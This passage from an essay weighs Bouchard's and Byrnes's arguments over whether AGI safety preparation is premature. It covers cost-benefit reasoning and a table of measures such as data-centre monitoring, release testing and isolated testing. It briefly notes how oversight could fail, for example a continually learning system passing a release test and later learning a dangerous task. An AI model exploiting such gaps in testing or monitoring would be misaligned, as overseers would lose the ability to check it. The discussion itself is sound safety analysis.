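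Ordinary insurance differs from Pascal's wager because the possible loss is finite and people can compare it with the cost of protection. Let *p* be the chance of a disaster, *H* the harm it would do, *f* the fraction of that harm which preparation would prevent, and *C* the cost of preparing. Preparation is worthwhile if:

*p* × *f* × *H* > *C*

As an invented example, suppose a disaster would cost a year of the world's economic output, about $100 trillion, and preparation would prevent 1 per cent of that harm. If the chance of disaster is 1 per cent, spending up to $10 billion is worthwhile. Bouchard's updated chance of AGI by the end of 2034 is 1 in 5,000. If AGI were certain to cause the disaster, which is unlikely, the limit at that chance would be $200 million. A low probability may therefore reduce the justified spending without eliminating it, but no spending is justified at any probability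 if preparation would prevent none of the harm.

Bouchard's better objection is therefore about *f*. Perhaps nobody knows how to make an undiscovered system safer. Techniques developed to control AI might even make an otherwise harmless system dangerous, so it isn't obvious which action is the cautious one.

A distant date doesn't by itself make preparation premature. Byrnes points out that climate policy routinely deals with 2055 and 2100, and that one American military programme has plans into the 2080s. Bouchard doesn't dispute this, but says that whether to start preparing 50 or 100 years ahead is a separate question from whether AGI will arrive by 2032. Byrnes also notes that climate change would be worse today if nobody had funded renewable energy research more than 30 years ago. But those researchers already had solar panels and wind turbines to improve. People preparing for an unknown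 kind of AI have less to work on, so it is harder for them to know whether early effort will be useful.

### Which preparations depend on the method

Bouchard compares today's safety research to aviation safety research by people who expect airships to carry all future passengers. Their studies of hydrogen and helium would be useless for aeroplanes. To show how hard it is to prepare for everything, Bouchard describes two futures. In one, AGI combines deep learning with hand-written rules and improves very suddenly. In the other, progress stays gradual, and researchers copy a mouse's brain in software in 2065 and a human brain in 2125. Those dates come from a survey of neuroscientists. Bouchard doubts that any single course of action makes sense for both futures.

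No complete plan would, but some measures need fewer assumptions than others.

| Preparation | What it assumes about the method |
|---|---|
| Studying the inner workings of today's LLMs | AGI will be an LLM or something similar |
| Monitoring large data centres | AGI will need a great deal of computation |
| Designing rewards that make an AI care about people | AGI will learn partly from rewards |
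| Testing a system once before release | The system will stop learning after the test |
| Testing systems in isolation and repeating the tests | Little, though the tests need adapting to the system |
| Protecting computer networks and preparing for pandemics | Almost nothing |

Byrnes agrees with Bouchard about much of the first half of the table. If a gaming card is enough to train AGI, tens of thousands of people could do it, and watching a few giant data centres would help only slightly. He also worries that campaigns against LLMs could backfire, because researchers trying to replace LLMs can present their own work as the safe alternative. Release testing would also be less reliable for a system with continual learning, since it could fail a dangerous task during the test and learn to do it a month later.

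Byrnes thinks people can study the next method in advance. If it will resemble the brain, researchers can examine brains today. He is trying to work out how the brain's rewards make people care about one another, and hopes to give an AI similar motives. This work would be useful for several designs that learn from rewards and make plans, including LeCun's. In 2023 Byrnes published a critique arguing that LeCun's design had no solution to alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals people intend. The critique is a counterexample to the claim that nobody can do specific safety work on an unbuilt system, although nobody can yet test whether it is right.

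How early preparation needs to start depends partly on how long it will take. Writing rules for isolating a new system would probably take a company only months, so it might wait for the first impressive results even if Byrnes is right that there will be little warning. Nobody knows how long alignment would take. Developers might hope to leave alignment to the new AI systems, but Byrnes expects any such system that could help with it to find inventing superintelligence much easier.

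Some current work, such as improving defences against hackers and epidemics, is useful whether or not AGI arrives. Bouchard sees little value in safety research that assumes LLMs will become AGI, but supports research on how chatbots should respond to people who are thinking about suicide. Work of this kind is the easiest to justify to someone who shares Bouchard's forecast, whereas the value of research on brain-like rewards depends much more on Byrnes being right about the next method.
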